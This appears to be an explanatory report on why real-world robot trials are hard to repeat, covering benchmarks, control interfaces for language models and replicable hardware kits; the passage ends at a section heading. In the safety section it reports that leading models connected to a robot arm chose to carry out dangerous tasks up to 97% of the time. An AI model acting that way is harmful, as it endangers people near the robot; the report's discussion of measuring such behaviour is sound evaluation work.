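# Reproducible Real-World Robot Testing and the Evaluation of Physical AI Capabilities and Safety

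## What a robot trial is and why its result is hard to repeat

A robot trial is one attempt by a robot at a task, from a prepared starting state to a recorded end. Researchers also call it a rollout or an episode. They run trials to find out what a robot can do when a particular program controls it, and they usually report the percentage that succeed. Trials are the basic evidence in physical AI, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to build systems that sense, act and learn in the physical world. Most of what researchers know about running trials well comes from manipulation, where an arm or hand moves objects.

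The percentages reported from robot trials are hard to repeat. A second laboratory that follows the same instructions may get a different figure, and so may the first laboratory a month later. This was mainly a problem for roboticists until general AI models began to control robots. Companies and governments may now want to base safety decisions on what those models do in trials.

### One trial from start to finish

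*ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) compares seven robot-control programs on twelve tabletop tasks. One task's instruction is "Put the eye drops into the basket". The robot is an SO-101, a small, largely 3D-printable arm that costs about $150. It stands in a workspace with cardboard walls and has one camera above it, one in front of it and one on its wrist. Roboticists call a particular robot body, with its sensors and low-level control software, an embodiment.

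An operator begins by clearing up after the previous attempt and placing the carton of eye drops somewhere within a permitted area. This step, called the reset, returns the scene and the robot to a specified starting state. That state, the initial condition, consists of the carton's position, the arm's pose and the lighting. The ArmnetBench operators varied the carton's position on purpose and did not record it, so nobody can check afterwards whether one program had easier positions than another. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), another tabletop benchmark, specifies each trial more tightly, with a reference image for the reset and a structured file that describes the scene.

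The operator then starts the policy, the program that controls the robot. The policy receives the camera pictures and the current positions of the arm's five joints and its gripper, and it returns new target positions. The arm moves, the cameras capture the changed scene, and the policy acts again. This repeats until the carton is in the basket or the operator ends the attempt, since the study set no standard time limit. The operator then marks the trial as successful, suboptimal (the carton reached the basket, but clumsily) or failed. Resetting and scoring together take the operator roughly ten seconds.

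Thirty trials of this kind give a success rate, the share of trials that meet the full success criterion. On the basket task, the best policy, called π0, reached 70%, another called ACT reached 63%, and the weakest reached 23%. But when the same carton had to go on a shelf, ACT failed all thirty trials, although the researchers had trained it on fifty human demonstrations for each task. ACT's 63% therefore means little without the task and the robot.

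### Specialised policies and general language models

Five of the seven ArmnetBench policies, including π0, are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers train a VLA on robot data to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot motions.

The alternative is to let a general-purpose language model, the kind that runs a chatbot, choose the motions itself. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "LLM as policy" and sets two conditions for it. The language model must control the robot without a learned motor policy in between, and its weights must not have been tuned for the robot or the task. The model picks a target position for the gripper, and ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles. In older systems, the language model usually only planned, and a trained policy or a scripted skill controlled the movement.

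A general language model became competitive as a robot policy in 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 specialised policies in Zhang and colleagues' simulated comparison. Two other language models scored close to zero with the same action interface, so the result does not extend to language models in general. A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) found that robot-specific policies still performed better in physical execution.

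### Why nobody can copy a physical test exactly

A question-answering benchmark is a file, so every laboratory that downloads it gets exactly the same questions, and often a fixed rule scores the answers. Some software tests are harder to repeat. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that tests built on websites or simulators are sensitive to the versions of the browser, the simulator and the model interface. But a careful team can record those versions and reinstall them.

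Unlike software, a robot's physical test setup cannot be copied exactly. *RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that hardware, lighting, workspace size and friction can all differ between laboratories. Even within one laboratory, nobody can put a carton back in precisely the same place, and the carton wears each time the gripper closes on it.

The feedback loop makes a trial even harder to repeat. Every movement the robot makes changes the next picture, whereas a language model's wrong answer in a written exam leaves the next question unchanged. If the gripper meets the carton a few millimetres off centre, the carton may tip over, and the policy then has to work from a different scene. The same model on the same physical setup can therefore produce different outcomes, which is the starting point of *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer,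 Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026). According to the evaluation notes in *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, small differences in object placement, lighting or wear can easily outweigh the real difference between two methods.

The way an object is laid out at the start of a trial can have a large effect on the result. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies that fold a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms. They laid the shirt out in five set ways and ran each policy five times on each layout. The overall success rates were similar, at 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded on three of the layouts and mostly failed on a fourth, so a team that happened to give one policy more of the easy layouts would have reported that it was clearly better.

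Then the laboratory reorganised its space, and the researchers reran one of the policies on four of the same layouts. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on those layouts before the reorganisation, but it failed in all eight new trials. That drop is too large to put down to luck. The researchers suspected that something in the surroundings had changed, and warned that such changes can badly hurt a policy's performance without being obvious to a person in the room.

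### Repeatability and reproducibility

The T-shirt result is a failure of repeatability, which means getting the same result again with the same team, robot and setup. Reproducibility, which means getting the same result with a different team or at a different site that follows the same protocol, is harder. When Dasari and colleagues ran one pouring experiment in two laboratory spaces, their performance measures changed by 20%.

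Other authors use these words differently. The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results have been confirmed, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A result is now "reproduced" if a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and "replicated" if a different team obtains it with a different setup. The same word may therefore have different meanings in a paper from 2019 and one from 2021.

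High repeatability does not guarantee reproducibility. A laboratory with a camera mounted at an odd angle will get the same distorted result every week, which makes the result look trustworthy. *ArmnetBench v0.1* is unusually explicit about the difference. It releases its software containers and trained policies, so others can run exactly the same programs. It rates scene consistency within one robot station as moderate because the room light varied. It does not establish whether two nominally identical stations would produce the same results, since each task ran on only one.

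The causes of a changed result fall into six groups:

- Hardware: parts wear and cameras slip, and one ArmnetBench station had a misaligned front camera for six of the seven policies.
- Scene: objects sit in slightly different places, daylight changes, and cartons get crushed.
- Operator: one person resets the scene more carefully than another, or gives up on a struggling robot sooner.
- Scoring: three of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, and two called it a failure while one called it a success.
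- Random choice of trials: thirty attempts are a small sample, and another thirty would give a somewhat different percentage.
- Selective reporting: *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, counted 89 papers with real-robot experiments, and 19 of them never say how many times the robot ran.

### Fixed setups and varied ones

Results are easier to repeat when testers fix the model of arm, the set of objects and the list of starting positions. CLIFT used identical layouts for every model it compared, so that a difference in success rate would reflect the policy rather than its luck with the layouts. But the success rates then describe only those layouts. Dasari and colleagues present this as a basic trade-off in robot benchmarking. A restrictive setup gives reproducible numbers about a narrow situation, and few laboratories can use it. A looser one, such as a shared list of objects,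 suits many laboratories and covers many situations, but the numbers are no longer comparable, because a detail like how often the robot receives commands can favour one method over another.

Even a perfectly fixed test, such as one run in simulation, may reveal little. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO, a popular benchmark whose tasks come with written instructions, a small model with no component for reading language scored at or near the best published results. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands its instructions.

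Gläßer and colleagues propose a compromise between the two, fixing the procedure for generating scenes instead of the scenes themselves. In their benchmark, a program randomly fills an IKEA shelf with doors, drawers and objects, and any laboratory can rebuild a particular arrangement from its code number. Participants know what kind of shelf to expect but not which one they will get, which makes it hard to tune a robot to the test. This approach requires more trials, because some shelves are harder than others and each robot needs enough of them for the differences to even out.

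The better design depends on the claim a team wants to make. It helps to keep the scene the same across trials when testing whether a new policy beats an old one, but a team that wants to predict how a robot will behave in kitchens it has never seen has to vary the scene and accept a less precise result.

### Early benchmarks and competitions

Roboticists have long tried to establish common ways to compare their robots. RoboCup, a yearly competition, began in 1997. But in everyday laboratory work, most groups still chose their own objects and tasks, so there was no common basis for comparing results. In *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research*, Calli, Walsman and colleagues (2015) tried to provide one with the YCB set, named after Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The set was a physical kit of household items and standard test pieces, with 3D scans and templates for writing test protocols.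 The team handed it out to research groups at conferences.

In the same year, Amazon's first Picking Challenge brought 26 teams to Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick twelve target items from a warehouse shelf stocked with 25 known products, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016). The organisers prepared five stocking patterns of equal difficulty, each worth up to 190 points. The winning team, from Berlin, picked ten correct items and scored 148, while about half the teams scored zero. Although the product list was published, the objects themselves varied. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which greatly affected the robots' vision systems. In 2016 the average picking score of the ten best teams rose by 38%, but *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) notes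 that the bins were also more cluttered that year, so the figure does not exactly measure a year's progress.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots run by the US military's research agency, held its finals in California in June 2015. WGBH's *At DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015) reported that 23 robots competed for a $2 million prize. Each had an hour to earn eight points for tasks such as driving a car, opening a door and climbing stairs. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own accounts in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*. The winning team, KAIST, ran into trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A robot called CHIMP performed very differently on the two days, whereas a two-legged rival performed much the same on both. The top six teams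 all reported major errors by their human operators, so the scores depended on the operators as well as the robots.

*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble et al., 2026) argues that every approach to testing so far involves a trade-off. Object kits are realistic and open to anyone, but nobody checks whether laboratories follow the protocol. Competitions are realistic and closely observed, but only teams that can travel take part, and the conditions are hard to recreate afterwards. Simulators are open and controlled, but their physics is only approximate.

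### Safety decisions that could rest on robot trials

One such decision is whether to let a language model run a robot near people. In King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, researchers who tested several models warned against giving them sole control of a robot in settings such as factories, care work and homes. An employer or regulator who wants to follow such advice, or relax it for a later model, needs results that hold outside the laboratory that produced them.

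Before releasing a model, AI developers must also decide whether its skill with robots calls for extra safeguards. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, has begun to collect evidence for this decision. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated robots and a real four-legged one. The timing of such tests matters because a model can be skilled with robots even when its maker presents it mainly as something else. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI's launch demonstrations for Astra showed computer work and 3D modelling, and that the video that drew wide attention to its control of a robot arm appeared the following week.

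Trials could also help decide whether a model's refusals, or the software that checks its commands, are good enough to rely on. Figures on this are already public. Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, reported that leading models connected to a robot arm chose to carry out dangerous tasks up to 97% of the time. Before acting on such a figure, a regulator would want to know how many trials it summarises, who scored them and whether another laboratory has obtained a similar result. The regulator would need to ask the same questions about a reassuring figure, since a robot can fail to pick up a knife because its camera has slipped rather than because the model refused.

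## Defining what is tested: model, control interface, robot and task

A robot trial tests a language model together with its control interface, the robot and the tasks. The control interface consists of the observations the model receives from particular cameras, the tools and types of command it can use, and its limits, which usually include how long it may run. A success rate applies to that specific combination and can change greatly when any part of it changes.

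Published success rates for GPT-6 Astra differ widely, even on the same tasks. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 22.48% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed tabletop robot, which put Astra first among 43 entries. In October, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), published by SenseNova, reported 81.9% on the same tasks. It also reported that Astra had failed all 11 attempts to put a plug into a socket with real robot arms.

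Robots' Last Exam, which appeared in November, is a simulated test of whole jobs such as making milk tea or working a till. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed none of the jobs when it had to act through a robot's body, according to Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

| Test | Model | Tasks | Control interface | Limit per trial | Trials | Robot | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
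| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 42 RoboDojo tasks | Hand-position targets for two arms | 100 model calls | 2,100 | Simulated | 22.48% |
| Cai and colleagues, normal limit | GPT-6 Astra, with demonstrations | 42 RoboDojo tasks | Hand-position targets for two arms | 200 to 1,900 control steps, depending on the task | 210 | Simulated | 27.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, extended limit | GPT-6 Astra, with demonstrations | 42 RoboDojo tasks | Hand-position targets for two arms | Up to ten times as many steps | The same 210, continued | Simulated | 81.9% |
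| Cai and colleagues, real arms | GPT-6 Astra, no demonstrations | Plug insertion | Hand-position targets for one arm | Usually 60 minutes | 11 | Real | 0% |
| Robots' Last Exam, from Sina Tech | GPT-6.2 Astra | 16 complete jobs | Mobile robot with two arms | A budget of unreported size | 16 | Simulated | 0% |
| Robots' Last Exam, from Sina Tech | GPT-6.2 Astra | The same 16 jobs | Two free-floating grippers and a movable camera | A budget of unreported size | 16 | Simulated | 6.25% (one job) |

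These figures do not contradict one another, because each row describes a different system or a different test.

### What changed between 22% and 82%

In Zhang and colleagues' trials, Astra received three camera pictures at each turn, along with the robot's measured position and the number of steps left. It then had to use one of two tools, one to set a target position, orientation and gripper opening for either arm or both, and the other to give up. Ordinary software rejected invalid targets, planned a path to valid ones and moved the arms. Astra then received new pictures and a measure of how far the hand was from its target.

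The prompt also described each task and its scoring stages, using text from the benchmark's wiki. The 40 specialised policies on the leaderboard ran without that text, so even in this ranking the systems had different information.

Cai and colleagues relaxed two restrictions. First, they let Astra study recorded demonstrations before the test, ten for each of 34 tasks. The other eight tasks had no demonstrations, so for those Astra studied the 340 recordings from the rest. It wrote notes, reference motions and short Python programs, which the researchers gave it unchanged at the start of every trial. Second, they let each trial run for up to ten times the normal number of control steps. The extra steps continued the same attempt, without resetting the scene. Astra's weights stayed fixed, it still received no object coordinates or depth images, and the success criteria were the same.

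Most of the gain came after the normal limit. Astra had succeeded in 58 of the 210 trials (27.6%) by that limit and in 172 by the end of the extended limit. With so few trials, chance could explain the difference between 27.6% and Zhang and colleagues' 22.48%.

Another of Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, a simulated humanoid test called SIMPLE, helps separate the effects of the two changes. In 80 matched trials with the normal limit, studying demonstrations raised Astra's successes from 65 to 77. With the extended limit, Astra succeeded 79 times with or without demonstrations. On those tasks, the demonstrations therefore mainly helped it finish sooner.

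Extra steps help because Astra can often detect a failed grasp and try another approach. A specialised policy might benefit too, but the published scores that Cai and colleagues used for comparison were all measured under the normal step limit. The 81.9% is therefore a poor measure of how far Astra is ahead of competing systems.

In simulation, with both restrictions lifted, Astra plugged in a charger in all five trials, a task it had failed 50 times out of 50 under Zhang and colleagues' conditions. It then failed every trial on three real arms. This difference cannot be attributed to the simulator's physics alone, because the real trials also used different arms and plugs, offered no demonstrations and took place under time pressure.

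Mistakes were also harder to recover from than in simulation. On one of the arms, a Franka 3, a first failed insertion typically drove the plug into the socket and made the robot stop automatically, so Astra could not keep correcting itself, which was how it had gained most in simulation. Astra did well on easier physical tasks, succeeding in 17 of 18 real-world trials of picking up and placing rigid objects.

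### Control interfaces, from joint torques to supervision

Berman and colleagues compared control interfaces directly, giving the same models several ways to operate a robot.

The most basic control interface has the model set the torque, or turning force, of each motor. The model receives the robot's state, chooses the torques, and receives the new state a moment later. A legged robot needs about 83 such decisions a second to stay upright, but language models that answer without extended reasoning make only one every two and a half to five seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator between calls so that models would not fail just for being slow. Their results are an upper bound on what these models could do with a real robot, because a real robot would fall over while waiting. Even with the pause, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a simulated four-legged robot balanced but could not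 make it stand up.

A model can avoid the speed problem by writing a controller, a Python program that turns sensor readings into motor commands and runs without waiting for the model. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote controllers for the four-legged robot that were about as good as those of the best Claude models, although they had been far behind when driving the motors directly. The ranking of the models therefore depended on the control interface. A two-legged robot was harder, and no model got one to stand up from a collapsed position.

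For a robot arm, the model can specify where the hand should go while ordinary software moves the joints. Berman and colleagues had the models control a simulated arm in a kitchen by sending seven numbers at a time: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. After each movement, the models received new pictures and force-sensor readings. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Pausing the simulator while the model computes its next command inflates these results less than it would for a robot that has to balance, because an arm bolted to a table does not fall over.

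The kitchen tasks came from LIBERO, the benchmark that Jiang and colleagues audited. Cai and colleagues later tested Astra on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version, and it succeeded in 786 of 800 trials at the normal limit. Astra also had a tool that converted a point in a picture into a position in space, and notes from earlier exploration of the tasks, so the increase from 5.5% to 98% cannot be attributed to progress in models alone.

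In the last interface, the language model supervises another policy. A VLA proposes the next movements, and the language model accepts, changes or rejects them. Berman and colleagues found that this worked far better than direct control of the arm. The VLA did better still on its own, because the language models overruled it when they should not have. The strongest language models helped only on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

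In Cai and colleagues' RoboDojo experiments, supervision helped overall. Alone, a VLA called π0.5 succeeded in 6.91% of trials and Astra in 15.56%. Together they succeeded in 25.83%. The result most likely differs because π0.5 was weak on these tasks and Astra was a better supervisor than the earlier models. But Astra had to check the actual movements. When it only set subgoals for π0.5 to carry out, the success rate was 5.83%.

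Success under supervision belongs to the pair, so it is not a case of "LLM as policy" in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

Seemingly minor choices about how a model commands a robot can matter as much as the choice of model. On BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household chores, Astra completed 1% of tasks when it specified joint angles for the arms and 37% when it specified hand positions. On RoboDojo, Cai and colleagues measured 9.72% with joint angles and 15.56% with hand positions, but they ran only 126 trials with each interface, so the difference could be due to chance.

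The same problem also appeared on a real robot with many-jointed hands. Astra failed three out of three grasps when it wrote its own code for closing the fingers, and succeeded in three out of three when a person had written the grasping scripts. There were only six trials, but in the successful ones a person had already solved part of the task.

### Whole jobs and single steps

Robots' Last Exam varied the robot's body instead of the commands. Nine models each attempted 16 jobs once with a simulated two-armed robot on wheels, and none completed any. They then attempted the same jobs with two free-floating grippers, which removed the limits of joints and a base. Sina Tech reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs with the grippers, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. Fable 5.2's improvement suggests that controlling the body was a large part of its difficulty,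 but one additional success is almost no evidence of this for Astra.

The length of the jobs also kept the scores down. When the organisers split them into 80 shorter tasks, each starting from a correct intermediate state, Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of those tasks. In a complete job, later steps start from whatever state the model left, so badly pressed coffee grounds can spoil the drink several steps later. A model can therefore score zero on complete jobs and still do many of their parts well, and a safety assessor may care about its performance on the complete jobs or on the parts.

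Three days before that launch, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had presented GPT-6.2 Astra much more favourably. Its test, AA-Robotics-Sim, has models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials and Fable 5.2 in 43, whereas Fable did better than Astra on the floating-gripper jobs.

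The tasks were shorter and varied widely in difficulty. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

### Practice before scoring

AA-Robotics-Sim also differs in letting the models practise. For each task, a model gets five practice trials, one after another, each in a new scene. It may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then scored on ten new runs, each starting from a copy of those files, in scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. The score therefore measures how well a model performs after a little experience of the robot. Artificial Analysis had previewed a physical counterpart, AA-Robotics, a month earlier, using robot arms in its own laboratory.

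"With demonstrations" can describe quite different tests. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration per task, either as pictures with hand positions or as a written description, and compared 340 trials with matching trials that had no demonstration. The overall success rate was lower with demonstrations. Cai and colleagues let Astra analyze several recordings at length and turn them into programs before the test began.

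Evaluators disagree about how much preparation is fair. Cai and colleagues argue that specialised policies learn from a benchmark's demonstrations, so a general model should be allowed to see them too. That is reasonable for comparing the two on the benchmark, but less so for predicting what a model will do in a new workplace, where nobody has recorded the task. Astra's results suggest that having demonstrations matters. Even with the extended limit, its success rate on RoboDojo was lowest, at 67.5%, on the group of tasks that had no demonstrations of their own.

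An evaluator who wants to show that a model *cannot* do something has another reason to allow practice, because a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its sixth.

### Time and cost per trial

A language model can take far longer to choose movements than the robot takes to make them. Under RoboDojo's normal limits, which allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Under the extended limit, the average trial took more than three and a half hours and used 38.6 million tokens, the fragments of text and images that a model processes. At Cai and colleagues' rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens, that is about $39 a trial and $8,100 for all 210 trials. The benchmark's usual 50 trials per task would have cost about $81,000, which may be why they ran only five per task.

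Robots' Last Exam also took a lot of time and computation. Fable 5.2 took about five hours per job and read about 54 million tokens, because it kept checking its work and writing programs.

A trial on a physical robot includes the time the model spends deliberating, whereas most simulators pause during it. When Astra controlled a real G1, deliberation took up about 90% of each run, and one attempt at moving an object took over an hour. Motors can overheat in that time, and a person has to stay beside the emergency stop.

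Cai and colleagues illustrated the problem in a simulated kitchen where time kept passing. Astra monitored an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late and the egg was charred.

Berman and colleagues chose a paused simulator because it shows what a faster version of the same model might do. A running clock gives a better idea of what the current version can do in a kitchen or factory. A score is misleading only when readers cannot tell which clock the evaluator used.

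### What to fix and publish

An evaluator should settle the following before the first scored trial and publish them with the result:

- Model version: the exact release, because a newer one is not always better at everything. Claude Opus 4.7 was much better than Opus 4.6 at correcting an incomplete turn with a four-legged robot, but its score for finding a way around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%.
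- Prompt: the full text, including general advice. Astra sometimes used the camera on an idle arm to look behind an obstacle, but Zhang and colleagues' prompt had suggested doing so.
- Tools: every command the model can give, with its units and limits, and any software that plans, checks or remembers on the model's behalf. When Cai and colleagues condensed the older parts of Astra's history into a summary, its success rate on RoboDojo went from 15.56% to 21.11% and it used two-thirds fewer tokens.
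- Reasoning effort: the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on Berman and colleagues' navigation tasks at the highest setting and 49 with a fixed allowance of 20,000 tokens.
- Call and time limits: the maximum number of model calls, control steps and minutes, and whether the world pauses between calls. If a trial continues past the normal limit, the evaluator should report the result at both points.
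- Cameras: their number, position and resolution, and how many past pictures the model keeps. With a single real arm, Astra could not see the mouth of a vase and dropped the flower beside it. With two arms, it moved the free one until its camera showed the vase, and got the flower in.
- Task wording: the exact instruction and the success criterion. One simulated task asks for three condiments to go into a box, but the scoring program also requires two of the bottles to stand upright, which the instruction never mentions.
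- Prior practice: any demonstrations, practice trials, notes or human-written scripts, and how they differ from the scored scenes. The evaluator should report their cost separately. On SIMPLE, Astra spent an average of 90 minutes and 8.3 million tokens studying each task before its first scored trial.

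## Keeping the hardware the same: copied kits and central test sites

An evaluator can publish the model version, prompt, tools and limits and still get a different result from a second robot of the same design. Motors, cameras and lights are never quite identical, and a policy that turns camera images into movements reacts to the differences. To reduce this variation, some researchers publish a kit that other laboratories can rebuild, while others keep the robots at one site and run everyone's policies there.

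### How two identical robots come to differ

Inexpensive robot arms do not go exactly where the software sends them, and each arm misses by a different amount. In *REPLAB*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) sent two arms of the same model to a grid of 25 points and measured where each hand stopped. One arm covered 87% of the commanded distance and the other 95%. For a target 20 centimetres away, the two hands would stop 1.6 centimetres apart, which is more than half the gripper's maximum opening of 3 centimetres. The team corrected for the error by dividing each command by that arm's ratio. Both hands then landed within 2 centimetres of the target, and within 1 centimetre near the middle of the workspace.

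Changing a camera's angle slightly shifts every object in the picture, so a policy that has learned to match places in the picture to places on the table reaches for the wrong spot. In *FurnitureBench*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that their trained policy was sensitive to changes in camera viewpoint and background. Camera faults can also make a comparison unfair within one laboratory. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, one station had a misaligned front camera and the two-armed station had a slightly blurry wrist camera. Both faults affected every policy except MolmoAct 2, which still came sixth of seven. Nobody knows how much better the other six would have done with good cameras.

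Lighting matters most to policies trained under only one kind of lighting. Yang and colleagues' trained grasping models needed about 4,000 new practice grasps, or a day and a half of robot time, to work under unfamiliar lighting and backgrounds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects together in simulation. π0.5's average score fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100, though the test does not separate the effect of lighting from the rest.

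Differences in timing are harder to see. A policy trained on movements recorded 25 times a second has learned commands that each last 40 milliseconds. If another laboratory's software sends 20 commands a second, the same movement takes a quarter longer. Delay is a separate problem, because the policy acts on a picture of a scene that has since changed. It can come from the cameras, the computer or the network, and it does more harm when an object is slipping than when it is lying still. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which teams sent policies to three-fingered robots in Germany. One team noticed that the tracking system sometimes reported a cube's position late or inaccurately. The team's program ignored doubtful readings and kept the last good one, and the team shared third place.

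The winning team in that competition made extra training data by rotating recordings from one of the robot's three fingers to the next, since the fingers are identical by design. But real fingers can differ in size and friction because of how they are manufactured, so the team had to adapt its training to compensate.

Wear adds further differences over time. Yang and colleagues' arms made more than 100,000 grasp attempts without needing a new motor, but people had to tighten screws and replace frayed cables. The effect of a worn gripper is hard to measure because the objects usually wear out over the same weeks. In ArmnetBench, for instance, the velcro in the cable tasks and the carton of eye drops both deteriorated.

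### Kits that other laboratories rebuild

REPLAB was an early attempt to remove these differences by copying the whole setup. Each copy cost about $2,000 and had an arm mounted upside down in a small frame, with a camera and a workspace. Starting with a ready-made arm and the remaining parts, an undergraduate with little robotics experience built one within three hours.

To align a new copy, the builder moved its camera until the picture matched one from the original. The copy could then reuse the original's calibration, the numbers that convert a point in the picture into a position for the arm. The average error was 0.87 centimetres on the first setup and 1.52 on the second. Yang and colleagues ran the same grasping method three times on each, and the numbers of objects it picked up over time matched closely. But the same team had built both setups. *ROBEL* (2019) introduced a kit for a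 robotic hand and a four-legged robot, and its developers had their results independently reproduced at a remote site.

FurnitureBench provided a tougher test. Its kit used a Franka Panda arm, a common research robot, with three cameras, an IKEA table, a green backdrop and furniture parts that any laboratory could 3D-print. Ten people each built a copy from the instructions in about three hours. Heo and colleagues then ran one trained policy on all ten copies, using a five-stage task of attaching a leg to a tabletop. On the copies, the policy completed 75% to 93% as many stages as it did on the original, averaging 84%.

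Heo and colleagues regard this as evidence that the benchmark is reproducible. The agreement is good for a physical test, but all ten copies did worse than the original. If the differences had been random, some copies should have done better. The policy had probably adapted to details of the original setup that the instructions did not capture. A laboratory that compared its new policy's results on a copy with the published figure would therefore start at a disadvantage.

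#### VLA-REPLICA

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, brought the cost down to about $1,050 and added control over the lighting. Their kit puts an SO-101 arm inside a photographer's light box, a white enclosure about 80 centimetres wide with its own lamps. Setting up a copy involves four steps:

1. The builder assembles the box, arm and cameras, using 3D-printed camera mounts.
2. A program lays the live picture from each camera over a picture from the original setup, and the builder moves the camera until they match.
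3. The builder fixes an AprilTag, a printed square that software can locate precisely, beside the arm. Its measured position and angle provide a second check on the camera.
4. The builder puts the arm in a standard L shape, records the reading of each motor, and then moves every joint through its full range.

The last step is necessary because each SO-101 motor reports its position as a number from 0 to 4095, and the number for the same pose differs from arm to arm. Huang and colleagues have the policy give its commands on a shared scale from −180 to 180, which software converts for each arm:

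motor command = zero reading + (half the joint's range ÷ 180) × shared command

Suppose a joint has a range of 2,000 motor steps, and its zero reading is 2,048 on one arm and 2,100 on another. A shared command of 45 becomes 2,298 on the first arm and 2,350 on the second, and both joints move to the same angle. Without the conversion, the second joint would be off by 52 steps, or about 4.6 degrees, which would put the end of a 30-centimetre arm more than 2 centimetres out of place. The method assumes that all SO-101 arms have nearly the same joint limits, so a builder who stops short of a limit in the last step will introduce an error.

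To test the kit, someone who had never used it built a second copy at a different location. Huang and colleagues tested four policies on the original kit and then on the copy. The tests included familiar tasks, which resembled the training demonstrations, and altered tasks, which used new colours or shapes, such as a yellow plate instead of a red or blue one.

| Policy | Familiar tasks, original | Familiar tasks, copy | Altered tasks, original | Altered tasks, copy |
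|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28% | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 40% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| π0 | 56% | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 68% | 73% | 67% |
| Average | 49% | 48% | 55% | 50% |

The policies ranked in the same order on both setups, and each policy's number of successes on the familiar tasks differed by at most two out of 25. This is the most direct evidence here that a cheap kit can give similar results in two places.

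The evidence is still limited because it comes from one copy and five trials per policy on each task. Even with all four policies combined, each setup had only 100 trials of the familiar tasks, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. Huang and colleagues also chose the tasks with the highest success rates on the original setup. Some of those rates were probably high partly by luck, so they would likely fall slightly on the copy even if the two setups were identical.

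#### ManipulationNet

ManipulationNet, which Chen and colleagues run separately from RoboDojo, standardises the objects and the procedure but lets each team use its own robot. For its peg-insertion test, the organisers supply steel pegs in five shapes and a transparent board with holes in four sizes, which leave gaps around the peg of 3 millimetres down to 0.02. The organisers make the boards to within 0.02 millimetres, so at the tightest fit, two acceptable boards could differ by as much as the gap. For a cable-routing test that needs less precision, teams print the board and fixtures themselves.

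The organisers also check how each team carries out the test. A team connects a separate camera to the project's software, which registers each trial with a central server as soon as the trial starts. Each team has a limited number of trials in a given period. The server sends a one-time code that the team must show to the camera, so nobody can submit an old recording. During the trial, the server requests a digital fingerprint of the current video frame at random moments. Afterwards, judges check that the uploaded video matches those fingerprints and the robot's activity log before scoring it.

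These checks make it hard to edit a video or hide a failed attempt. They do not make the robots alike, so a difference between two teams' scores could come from their grippers as easily as from their policies. A fingerprint also cannot prove that no one out of view was steering the robot.

#### Costs and blind spots of kits

A kit can be cheap to buy, but each laboratory has to build and maintain its own. It can then run as many trials as it likes without waiting for anyone. A full kit such as VLA-REPLICA removes most differences in camera angle, lighting and motor readings, but smaller differences remain, such as those in friction and wear. Laboratories may also stop following the instructions over time. Like any fixed setup, a kit gives little idea of how a policy would behave in an ordinary kitchen.

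### One site that runs everyone's policies

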